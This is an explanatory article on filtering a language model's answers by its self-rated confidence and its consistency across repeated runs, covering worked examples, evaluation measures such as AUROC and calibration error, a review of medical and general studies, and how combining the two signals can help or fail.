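# Selecting a language model's more accurate answers by its stated confidence and its consistency across repeated runs

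## What are the two signals, and what does selecting answers by them mean?

A large language model generates text one short piece, or token, at a time. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. In selective answering, a system scores each answer for reliability, keeps those with good scores and withholds the rest. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists ways a system can handle a doubtful answer: decline to answer, check the claim against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model or hand it to a human expert.

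Two such scores need only the text the model returns. Self-rated confidence is the number or grade a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct; many papers call it "verbalized confidence". Answer consistency is the share of repeated runs on one question that return the most common answer; papers also call it "self-consistency" or "agreement". Each is a weak guide to correctness, so selection keeps the answers that score high on both, in the hope that this smaller set is more accurate.

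### One question, five runs

Take the question "In what year did a telegraph cable first carry a message across the Atlantic?" A program sends it to a model five times, each time in a fresh conversation, and requests a year and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. Suppose these replies come back (the figures are invented):

| Run | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1858 | 90 |
| 2 | 1858 | 85 |
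| 3 | 1866 | 70 |
| 4 | 1858 | 95 |
| 5 | 1858 | 90 |

The majority answer, meaning the most frequent one, is 1858. Four of the five runs returned it, so answer consistency is 4/5, or 0.8. To combine the five ratings into one number, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) averages the ratings from the runs that gave the majority answer, here (90 + 85 + 95 + 90)/4 = 90. It leaves out the 70 because that rating is for a different answer.

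The program then compares the two numbers with thresholds the operator set beforehand. A joint filter keeps an answer only if both signals pass. With thresholds of 0.8 for consistency and 85 for confidence, it keeps 1858. If the operator had required all runs to agree, the filter would have withheld 1858, even though it is correct. The alternative to a joint filter is a combined score, a single number computed from both signals and compared with a single threshold.

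The program never looks up the right answer. Correctness is measured only when someone tests the filter on questions with known answers.

### Self-rated confidence

The model generates the rating as text, like the rest of its reply, so the wording of the request matters. Del and colleagues wrote three versions, each with a scale from 1 to 100. In the simplest, they ask the model for its overall confidence that the final answer is correct. In another, they ask it to base the rating on the quality of the reasoning, where 1 means fatally flawed reasoning, 50 means mixed support and 100 means an airtight argument. In the third, which they used for their main results, they tell the model to treat its answer as fixed and rate its own certainty, paying attention to hedging, hesitation and self-correction.

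They used each version in two ways. In one, the model puts the rating on the last line of its reply, directly after the answer. In the other, a second pass receives the question, the full reasoning and the answer, and returns a rating. This takes one more run. In mathematics, the six resulting methods ranged from 67.6 to 73.8 on a 100-point scale of ranking quality (AUROC, explained below), so a reported rating means little without the prompt that produced it.

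Wang and Zhang describe other formats for stated confidence. Some prompts request several candidate answers with a probability for each, and one of these includes a "None of the above" option and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Other methods infer confidence from phrases such as "I am not very sure". A person or another model must assign each phrase a number before the confidence can be compared with a threshold, a step that numerical ratings don't need.

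### Answer consistency

Consistency is measured on a finer scale when there are more runs. With two runs, it is 1 if the answers agree and 0.5 if they disagree. Del and colleagues break the resulting tie for the majority answer at random. With five runs, consistency can take five values. Del and colleagues generated ten replies per question and computed their main results from random subsets of up to eight.

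Repeated runs differ because the model draws each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so five runs would give nearly the same reply and their agreement would carry almost no information. Consistency scores measured at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable. Del and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperatures, 1.0 for one model and 0.6 for two others. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 and, for most of its tests, five runs.

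The program also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. For a multiple-choice letter or a number, exact match works once the program has removed stray words and punctuation. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "in 1858" and "the year was 1858". Semantic entropy, a method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, groups replies by meaning. A separate model checks whether one reply implies another, and two replies go in the same group if each implies the other. The share of replies in the largest group can then serve as answer consistency.

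Semantic entropy uses all the groups. If p_k is the share of replies in group k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when every reply falls into one group. Five replies that split 3–2 and five that split 3–1–1 both have a consistency of 0.6, but their entropies (with natural logarithms) are 0.67 and 0.95. The second is higher because the two replies outside the largest group also disagree with each other.

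Hobelsberger and colleagues average the similarity of all pairs of replies instead of grouping them, which puts the result on a different scale. Four of the five telegraph replies agree, so the majority answer's share is 0.8, but only six of the ten pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be reused in another that measures consistency differently. Similarity measures can also mislead. Wang and Zhang warn that replies close in meaning may still differ in a crucial detail. Two sentences identical except for the year would be an example.

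### What access the signals need

Both signals work with any model that takes a question and returns text. Wang and Zhang stress this advantage because the interfaces to many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities the models assign to their tokens.

Where those probabilities are visible, users can compute other scores. Token probability, in its simplest form, is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. It takes almost no computation beyond a single run, though longer answers get lower values by construction. P(True) requires a second prompt containing the question, a proposed answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Hobelsberger and colleagues write that modern interfaces often do return token probabilities, which seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's account. Access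 evidently varies between providers. The two text-only signals don't require these probabilities, though consistency multiplies the computation for each question by the number of runs.

### Ten answers, ranked and cut

Judging a signal requires many questions. Suppose a model has answered ten, and someone has marked the answers. The table lists them from highest to lowest self-rated confidence. For each row, the last two columns show the result of keeping that answer and all those above it.

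| Answer | Rating | Correct? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| B | 98 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| C | 97 | yes | 30% | 100% |
| D | 96 | no | 40% | 75% |
| E | 95 | yes | 50% | 80% |
| F | 94 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| G | 92 | no | 70% | 71% |
| H | 91 | yes | 80% | 75% |
| I | 88 | no | 90% | 67% |
| J | 85 | no | 100% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the system keeps. Selective accuracy is the share of kept answers that are correct, and selective risk is one minus that. Without a filter, the model answers six of the ten questions correctly. A threshold of 90 keeps eight answers, six of them correct, so coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 75%. Raising the threshold to 97 keeps three answers, all correct, so coverage falls to 30% and selective accuracy rises to 100%.

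A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens. A stricter threshold lowers selective risk only if the answers it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps, so the curve can be jagged, as it is in the example. Tightening the filter there from six kept answers to four removes two correct answers and keeps the wrong answer D, which raises selective risk from 17% to 25%.

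AURC, the area under this curve, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. With ten answers, it can be calculated as the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.19. A random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the model's overall error rate. A perfect order, with all six correct answers first, would give 0.11 rather than zero, because the curve ends at full coverage, which includes all four errors.

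AUROC looks at the order alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and in 20 of them the correct answer has the higher rating. AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. (Papers often multiply by 100 and would report 83.)

AURC and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a more accurate model gets nine of ten questions right but rates its answers at random. Its expected AUROC is only 0.5, but its expected AURC is 0.10, which is better (lower) than the 0.11 the first model would get with a perfect ranking. AURC depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, so it compares signals fairly only when they are applied to the same answers.

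### A badly calibrated score can still rank well

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The ratings on the ten answers average 93.5, but only 60% of the answers are correct, so the model is grossly overconfident.

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, Hobelsberger and colleagues sort answers into ten equal ranges of confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range. They then weight each gap by the range's share of the answers and add the results. Here only two ranges contain answers. The two answers rated in the eighties have an average confidence of 86.5 and neither is correct, so the gap is 86.5 points. The eight rated in the nineties have an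 average confidence of 95.25 and 75% are correct, so the gap is 20.25 points. The weighted sum is 33.5 points.

The AUROC is still 0.83. Subtracting 33.5 from every rating lowers the average to 60 but doesn't change the order, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. A threshold of 63.5 then keeps the same three answers as 97 did before. Conversely, a score of 60 for every answer is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, since 60% of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't be used to choose which answers to keep.

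Del and colleagues evaluate their signals by AUROC because self-ratings are often on the wrong scale and consistency changes in coarse steps that depend on the number of runs. But calibration matters when someone takes these numbers at face value. A user who keeps every answer rated 90 or higher may expect at least 90% of them to be right, but only 75% are.

### Origins

The idea of withholding doubtful answers is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) applied statistical decision theory to the machine reading of badly printed characters. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and sought the system with the lowest expected penalty, or the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the cost-based model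 of the reject option. In its simplest version, a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, so the system should answer when the probability of error is below c. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the limit is 10%. This rule requires actual probabilities of error, not just a score that ranks answers well.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, shifted attention to the trade-off between risk and coverage. They studied cases in which at least one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. A system can then avoid all errors by answering only where every classifier that fits the training data agrees, because the perfect one is among them. This rule resembles accepting a language model's answer only when all repeated runs agree, but the guarantee does not apply there because the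 runs are draws from one model and may all be wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this approach to image classifiers. They argued that meaningful penalties are hard to set in many applications, such as an autopilot that disengages itself, and let the user choose a tolerable error rate instead. Their method ranks labelled examples by a confidence score and searches for the threshold that keeps the most answers while staying within that rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, in which the user sets a minimum coverage and the system minimizes risk.

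For each candidate threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv computed an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of answers kept and the number of errors among them, rather than relying on the sample's error rate. In the ten-answer example above, three answers were kept and none were wrong. With the threshold fixed in advance and at 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 63%; zero errors among 300 kept answers would lower the bound to 1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, at a coverage of almost 60%.

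They also compared a score from a single pass through the network with one that measured how stable the output was across repeated passes with random parts of the network turned off. On two smaller image collections, the two scores gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet, with one guess per image and 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the single-pass score and more than 20% with the repeated-pass score.

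Del and colleagues trace the two language-model signals to 2022. For agreement between runs, they cite Xuezhi Wang and colleagues' *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, which used repeated runs to find a better answer by majority vote. For confidence stated in words, they cite *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Both signals were developed on single questions with single answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. They found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

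## How well does each signal work on its own?

Each signal usually beats chance, but neither reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. For most models, self-rated confidence has an AUROC between 0.5 (chance) and 0.75. The AUROC for answer consistency varies more, from barely above 0.5 to above 0.8, depending on the model and the temperature. Researchers disagree about which signal is stronger.

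Medical researchers often report a correlation (r) instead, between the score and correctness coded as 1 or 0. If half the answers are right and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a typical "weak" signal with an r of 0.2 has an AUROC of about 0.61.

### Ratings crowd near the top

Much of the early evidence comes from medical exams. In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023), GPT-4 answered 1,956 questions and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.93 for right answers and 4.77 for wrong ones. Of the 294 wrong answers, 292 had a rating of 4 or 5, so requiring a rating of at least 4 would have filtered out only two errors.

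A finer scale doesn't solve this. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models typically gave ratings above 80, in multiples of 5, so in practice they used only four or five of the 101 possible values.

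Because so few confidence values are in use, an operator has few thresholds to choose from, and most of them barely separate right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the best threshold, 98, kept 95% of the right answers but also 91% of the wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 60% to 61%. Filtering worked better for GPT-4o, where a threshold of 92 kept 66% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. Across the nine models, AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, the most accurate.

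On the same answers, the probability the models assigned to the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87. The models' internal computations therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from their ratings.

Even when confidence ratings aren't crowded together, those for right and wrong answers can overlap. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 exam questions, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100% among the four answer options, which made lower figures more common. Mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The gap was 3.1 points for the six most accurate models and 0.1 for the other six.

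The largest gaps in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers were 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and 5.4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so its gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60 if the ratings follow bell curves. Models with higher average confidence weren't necessarily more accurate. Qwen2-7B averaged 76% confidence with 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% accuracy.

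### Consistency did better in the early medical studies

Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, asked GPT-4 each of 340 questions seven times, in separate sessions. Accuracy was 86.5% on the half of the questions where all seven answers agreed, 52.7% where six agreed, and 43.4% where five did. The two lower figures seem to count every answer, including those that differed from the majority, so they somewhat understate how often the majority answer was right. Even so, a single differing answer was a strong sign that the majority answer might be wrong.

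Schubert and colleagues also found that more consistent answers were more often right, in a smaller test with 50 runs on each of 100 questions. GPT-4 was right on 78 of the 96 questions where more than 75% of its replies agreed, and on one of the other four. Four questions are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

*Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Hanss, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two signals by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each answer 150 multiple-choice questions ten times. Consistency correlated with correctness at r = 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Self-rated confidence had essentially no correlation with correctness for either model. GPT-4o's average confidence rating was 82.0 on questions it got right and 81.8 on those it got wrong.

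Most consistency scores here are at the maximum, so the correlation can't be converted to AUROC by assuming bell curves. But GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. Treating unanimity as a yes-or-no signal instead, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

For GPT-3.5, the correlation with consistency was weaker, at about 0.3. The correlation with its self-rated confidence is unclear, because it is weakly negative in the abstract but weakly positive (r = 0.21) in the results table.

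The comparison with confidence was uneven. Hanss and colleagues asked for the rating before the model answered, so it predicted success on the question and could not reflect the particular answer. GPT-4 rated itself below 20 on most questions, including 65% of those it got right, so its ratings didn't cluster near the top of the scale as models' ratings usually do. The ten answers weren't independent, because each new prompt listed the model's earlier answers. Hanss and colleagues did this deliberately to bring out inconsistency in few trials.

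These medical results come from models dating from 2022 to 2024. They show that both signals can carry information and that confidence can fail badly, but they don't show how well either signal performs today.

### What later models show

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks. After each answer, the model used a 1-to-10 scale to rate its confidence and six other qualities, including its understanding, its ability and the effort the task took.

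Confidence was rarely the best predictor of failure. Ratings of effort and ability usually did better, with effort scored in reverse because high effort signals a likely error. On standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale) for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that scored well by chance. Effort did best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on recall.

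So the weakness persists in newer models, although asking models for their confidence may itself cause part of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not compare these ratings with answer consistency.

### Consistency can crowd too

Consistency does little to separate right answers from wrong ones when a model almost always repeats itself. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) ran multiple-choice questions ten times at several temperatures and called an answer consistent if at least nine runs agreed. The table shows results for three of their models on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. The last column gives the AUROC of this yes-or-no signal, calculated from their rounded percentages. The exact share of runs that agreed could rank answers more finely.

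| Model | Temperature | Questions with consistent answers | Accuracy on those | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 0.67 |

At the lower temperature, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on nearly every question, and 18% of all its answers were consistent and wrong. Raising the temperature made consistency more informative for all three models. It also lowered the 8B model's overall accuracy from 64.5% to 61.6%, while the accuracy of the two larger models barely changed.

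### The October 2026 measurement study

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) makes the most detailed direct comparison. The study committed to its hypotheses and pass rules in advance. It tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets, giving 30 combinations of model and question set with 500 questions in each. Three sets tested factual recall (PopQA questions about popular entities, PopQA questions about obscure entities, and SimpleQA) and three tested mathematics (GSM8K, easier MATH problems, and harder MATH problems).

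To measure consistency, Ghosh and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times at a temperature of 0.8. For self-rated confidence, their main analysis used five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they mapped to probabilities. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations from before it starts to answer, to predict whether its ten answers would disagree.

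They then scored the signals by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability error

Uncertainty equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Reliability error measures miscalibration, and resolution measures discrimination. With the answers sorted into bands by score, resolution is the average squared gap between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy, weighted by band size. A score that is the same for every answer has zero resolution.

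All three signals were available for 842 test questions from 10 of the 30 cells, and the models got 28% of these right. The results were:

| Signal | Expected calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer consistency | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

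Consistency had twice the resolution of confidence and the best Brier score, although its calibration was the worst. Giving every answer a 28% chance of being correct would produce a Brier score of about 0.20 (0.28 × 0.72), which equals the uncertainty term in the score's decomposition. Confidence improved on that baseline by 15% and consistency by 28%.

After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated confidence within each cell, it looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the cell's average accuracy, which is unhelpful for selecting answers. In nine of the ten cells, it never exceeded 50%.

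Consistency's advantage within a task may be larger than twofold, because the comparison pools cells of differing difficulty. A signal gains resolution if it separates easy cells from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers within a cell. Differences in cell difficulty were also the main reason the rank correlation between ratings and the probe rose from 0.09 before calibration to 0.83 after it. If cell difficulty accounted for 0.02 of each signal's resolution, for example, confidence would have 0.012 left and consistency 0.044, nearly four times as much.

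The evidence is also limited because ratings were usable in only 12 of the 30 cells, partly because a rule fixed in advance excluded any cell with fewer than three distinct values. The 7B base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, failed this rule on all six sets because it used essentially two labels. Ghosh and colleagues also predicted that consistency would be the best calibrated signal, but this prediction failed. On the larger pooled test data, they could not distinguish the three calibration errors.

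Consistency's advantage required about ten times as much computation. The probe avoids this extra computation but requires access to the model's internals. Its readings from early layers on recall questions may also reflect little more than surface features. At the shallowest layer where the probe became informative, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well in nine of 11 recall cells.

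### A rating depends on how someone requests it

Ghosh and colleagues collected confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, the five labels, and a choice to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the formats measured the same underlying quantity, they should rank questions in much the same order, so the researchers required rank correlations of at least 0.60. They found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

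This is partly because the numerical ratings barely varied, and a nearly constant score can't correlate strongly with anything. Of 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models' choices about whether to answer were also inconsistent with their ratings. Under the scoring rule, answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.

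Smaller changes in wording also affect stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and varied the request for a rating in seven ways, by changing the numerical scale, replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", or offering verbal options. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one of its answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Of the five methods they compared across nine models, stated confidence was the most sensitive to wording, though it was less so in larger models. They did not test consistency.

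They also checked whether confidence changes when the answer does. On this measure, stated confidence did no better than random numbers, so it may track how hard a question looks more than whether a particular answer is right. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question still reached an AUROC of 0.83.

A model's stated confidence also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models gave higher confidence ratings to answers presented as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points on a percentage scale and 27 points with verbal labels. A confidence threshold set for one placement may therefore fail for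 the other.

Some results are more stable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that their ratings of effort, ability and the other new qualities were robust to replacing numbers with words.

### Which signal is stronger?

Ghosh and colleagues found that consistency was the most informative single signal they measured. Del and colleagues studied reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and ranked self-rated confidence first when both signals used the same number of runs. The number of runs and the type of model probably explain most of this disagreement. Prompt wording could explain much of the rest, while answer format and the choice of measure explain less.

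Ghosh and colleagues compared ten answers with one rating per question, as did Hanss and colleagues. Del and colleagues averaged ratings over several runs, so confidence also benefited from repetition. With one run, consistency is always 1, so only confidence can distinguish between answers. Both rankings could therefore be true of a single model, since consistency across ten answers might do better than one rating but worse than the average of ten. Averaging might not have helped confidence in the Qwen2.5 models, though, because so many of their ratings were near the maximum.

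The models also differed. The five Qwen2.5 models are all small, and none is a reasoning model. Two trends suggest that confidence becomes more useful relative to consistency as models improve. The AUROC of confidence rose with accuracy across the nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, and the larger models in the study by Pinhanez and colleagues repeated their answers so often that consistency became much less useful. GPT-4 is a counterexample, because its consistency still worked well on psychiatry questions at 84% accuracy.

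There is little direct evidence that training a model to reason improves its self-assessment. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested a related signal, P(True). On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.49 for an 8B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary Qwen-7B. However, Phalod scored the answer options directly, without letting the model reason first, which removes the main advantage a reasoning model might have.

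Prompt wording could affect how well stated confidence works. GPT-4o's confidence was almost useless when Hanss and colleagues asked for it before the answer, but had an AUROC of 0.70 when Bentegeac and colleagues asked for it alongside the answer. The two studies used different medical questions, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Del and colleagues used the same mathematics questions throughout, and AUROC still varied by six points across their six ways of obtaining a rating, which could change which signal does better when the two are close.

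Answer format is a weaker explanation, because consistency came out ahead both on the multiple-choice psychiatry questions and on the short answers and mathematics problems that Ghosh and colleagues used. The choice of measure can change which signal comes out ahead. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, confidence does better than consistency on calibration error but worse on resolution. But Del and colleagues used AUROC, which measures discrimination, as resolution does, so switching between the two would more plausibly change the size of the gap than its direction.

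## Why can two weak signals select better than one?

An operator can use both signals without deciding which is stronger. If each signal is low on wrong answers where the other is high, keeping only answers where both are high lets fewer errors through than either signal alone. But if both are high on the same wrong answers, the second signal may add nothing or even make the selection worse.

### Multiplying the evidence

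Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain and is simplest in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right (the figures in this example are invented). Before anyone looks at the signals, the odds that an answer is right are 700 to 300, or 2.33.

Each reading of a signal multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the reading occurs among right answers divided by how often it occurs among wrong ones. If self-rated confidence is above its threshold for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, high confidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and low confidence has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If consistency is high for 75% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, high consistency has a ratio of 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 and low consistency has a ratio of 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. Both are weak as yes-or-no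 signals, with an AUROC of 0.65 for confidence and 0.725 for consistency.

If the signals are independent among right answers and also independent among wrong ones, their ratios multiply:

odds after both signals = prior odds × ratio for confidence × ratio for consistency

An answer that is high on both signals has odds of being correct of 2.33 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33, or 90.3%.

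Independence among wrong answers means that 50% of them have high confidence whether or not they are consistent. Both signals are then high for 50% × 30% = 15% of the 300 wrong answers, or 45. Among the 700 right answers, both are high for 80% × 75% = 60%, or 420. The full table is:

| Confidence | Consistency | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 420 | 45 | 465 | 90.3% |
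| High | Low | 140 | 105 | 245 | 57.1% |
| Low | High | 105 | 45 | 150 | 70.0% |
| Low | Low | 35 | 105 | 140 | 25.0% |

Filtering on confidence alone keeps the first two rows and gives 78.9% accuracy at 71% coverage. Filtering on consistency alone keeps the first and third rows and gives 85.4% accuracy at 61.5% coverage. Filtering on both keeps only the first row, which raises accuracy to 90.3% but lowers coverage to 46.5%.

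Keeping fewer answers doesn't by itself explain the gain, because dropping 150 of the 615 consistent answers at random would leave the expected accuracy at 85.4%. But if consistency had more than two levels, a stricter threshold on it might also have raised accuracy, so a fair comparison between the joint filter and a single signal requires equal coverage.

The signals conflict in the third row. Their ratios, 0.4 and 2.5, multiply to 1, so these answers are right 70% of the time, the same as the model's overall accuracy.

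The independence condition applies to right answers and wrong answers separately. Across all 1,000 answers, the two signals are correlated because right answers are more likely to be high on each. Confidence is high for 76% of the consistent answers and 64% of the inconsistent ones. A correlation across all answers therefore can't show by itself whether the signals share their errors.

### When both signals miss the same errors

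Now suppose that 75 wrong answers are high on both signals instead of 45. Confidence is still high for 150 wrong answers and consistency for 90, and the counts of right answers stay the same, so each signal used alone performs as before.

| Confidence | Consistency | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 420 | 75 | 495 | 84.8% |
| High | Low | 140 | 75 | 215 | 65.1% |
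| Low | High | 105 | 15 | 120 | 87.5% |
| Low | Low | 35 | 135 | 170 | 20.6% |

The joint filter now gives 84.8% accuracy at 49.5% coverage. Consistency alone gives higher accuracy, 85.4%, and higher coverage, 61.5%. Also requiring high confidence removes 15 wrong answers and 105 right answers from the consistent ones. Someone who multiplied the two ratios without checking for independence would still expect 90.3% accuracy.

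Bayes' rule holds here too, but the second ratio has to come from the answers that passed the first signal:

odds after both signals = prior odds × ratio for consistency × ratio for confidence among consistent answers

Among consistent answers, confidence is high for 80% of the right ones (420 of 525) and 83% of the wrong ones (75 of 90). The ratio of these percentages is 0.96, so high confidence slightly lowers the odds that a consistent answer is right. Among inconsistent answers, confidence is high for 80% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.24. Confidence is informative only when consistency is low, the kind of interaction tested in the next section.

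The joint filter is exactly as accurate as consistency alone when 72 wrong answers are high on both signals, because confidence is then high for 80% of both the right and the wrong consistent answers. If no wrong answer were high on both, the joint filter would be 100% accurate. If all 90 consistent wrong answers also had high confidence, its accuracy would be 82.4%. The AUROC of each signal is the same in all these cases, so an operator can't tell whether to combine the signals by measuring them separately.

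Overlap among right answers raises the joint filter's accuracy, because more of them pass both thresholds. Some overlap is likely, since easy questions tend to score high on both signals. In the second table, the correlation between the signals among wrong answers is 0.44. If it were also 0.44 among right answers, 473 of them would pass both thresholds and the joint filter's accuracy would be 86.3%. That is only 0.9 points above consistency alone, and coverage would still be lower.

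The effect of shared errors also depends on the rule. A filter that keeps an answer when at least one signal is high has 77.3% accuracy at 86% coverage in the first table. In the second, accuracy rises to 80.1% at 83% coverage because fewer wrong answers score high on either signal. Both figures in the second table are better than those for confidence alone. Medical researchers also combine test results using "and" and "or". *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* calls these combinations "logic rules" and applies them to prostate cancer screening, where researchers want a second marker to reduce the false alarms of the standard blood test.

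Models that answer questions about images provide some direct evidence that confidence and consistency overlap only partly. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) had a smaller model rephrase each question up to five times and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer, not as a stated rating. Groups of more consistent answers contained more high-confidence answers but also many low-confidence ones. Khan and Fu show examples of confident wrong answers that changed when the question was reworded, and of low-confidence right answers that did not. A filter that requires both high confidence and high consistency would correctly reject the first kind but also discard the second. Combining the signals can help only if they rank answers differently, but different rankings don't guarantee a gain, because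 random noise in either signal would also produce them.

### The best possible rule

At any given coverage, the most accurate way to select answers is to rank them by their probability of being right, given both signals, and keep the top ones. Suppose a rule keeps 100 answers that are confident but not consistent (57.1% right in the first table) and withholds 100 that are consistent but not confident (70.0% right). Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and adds about 13 right answers to those kept. Any rule that departs from the ranking can be improved by such a swap.

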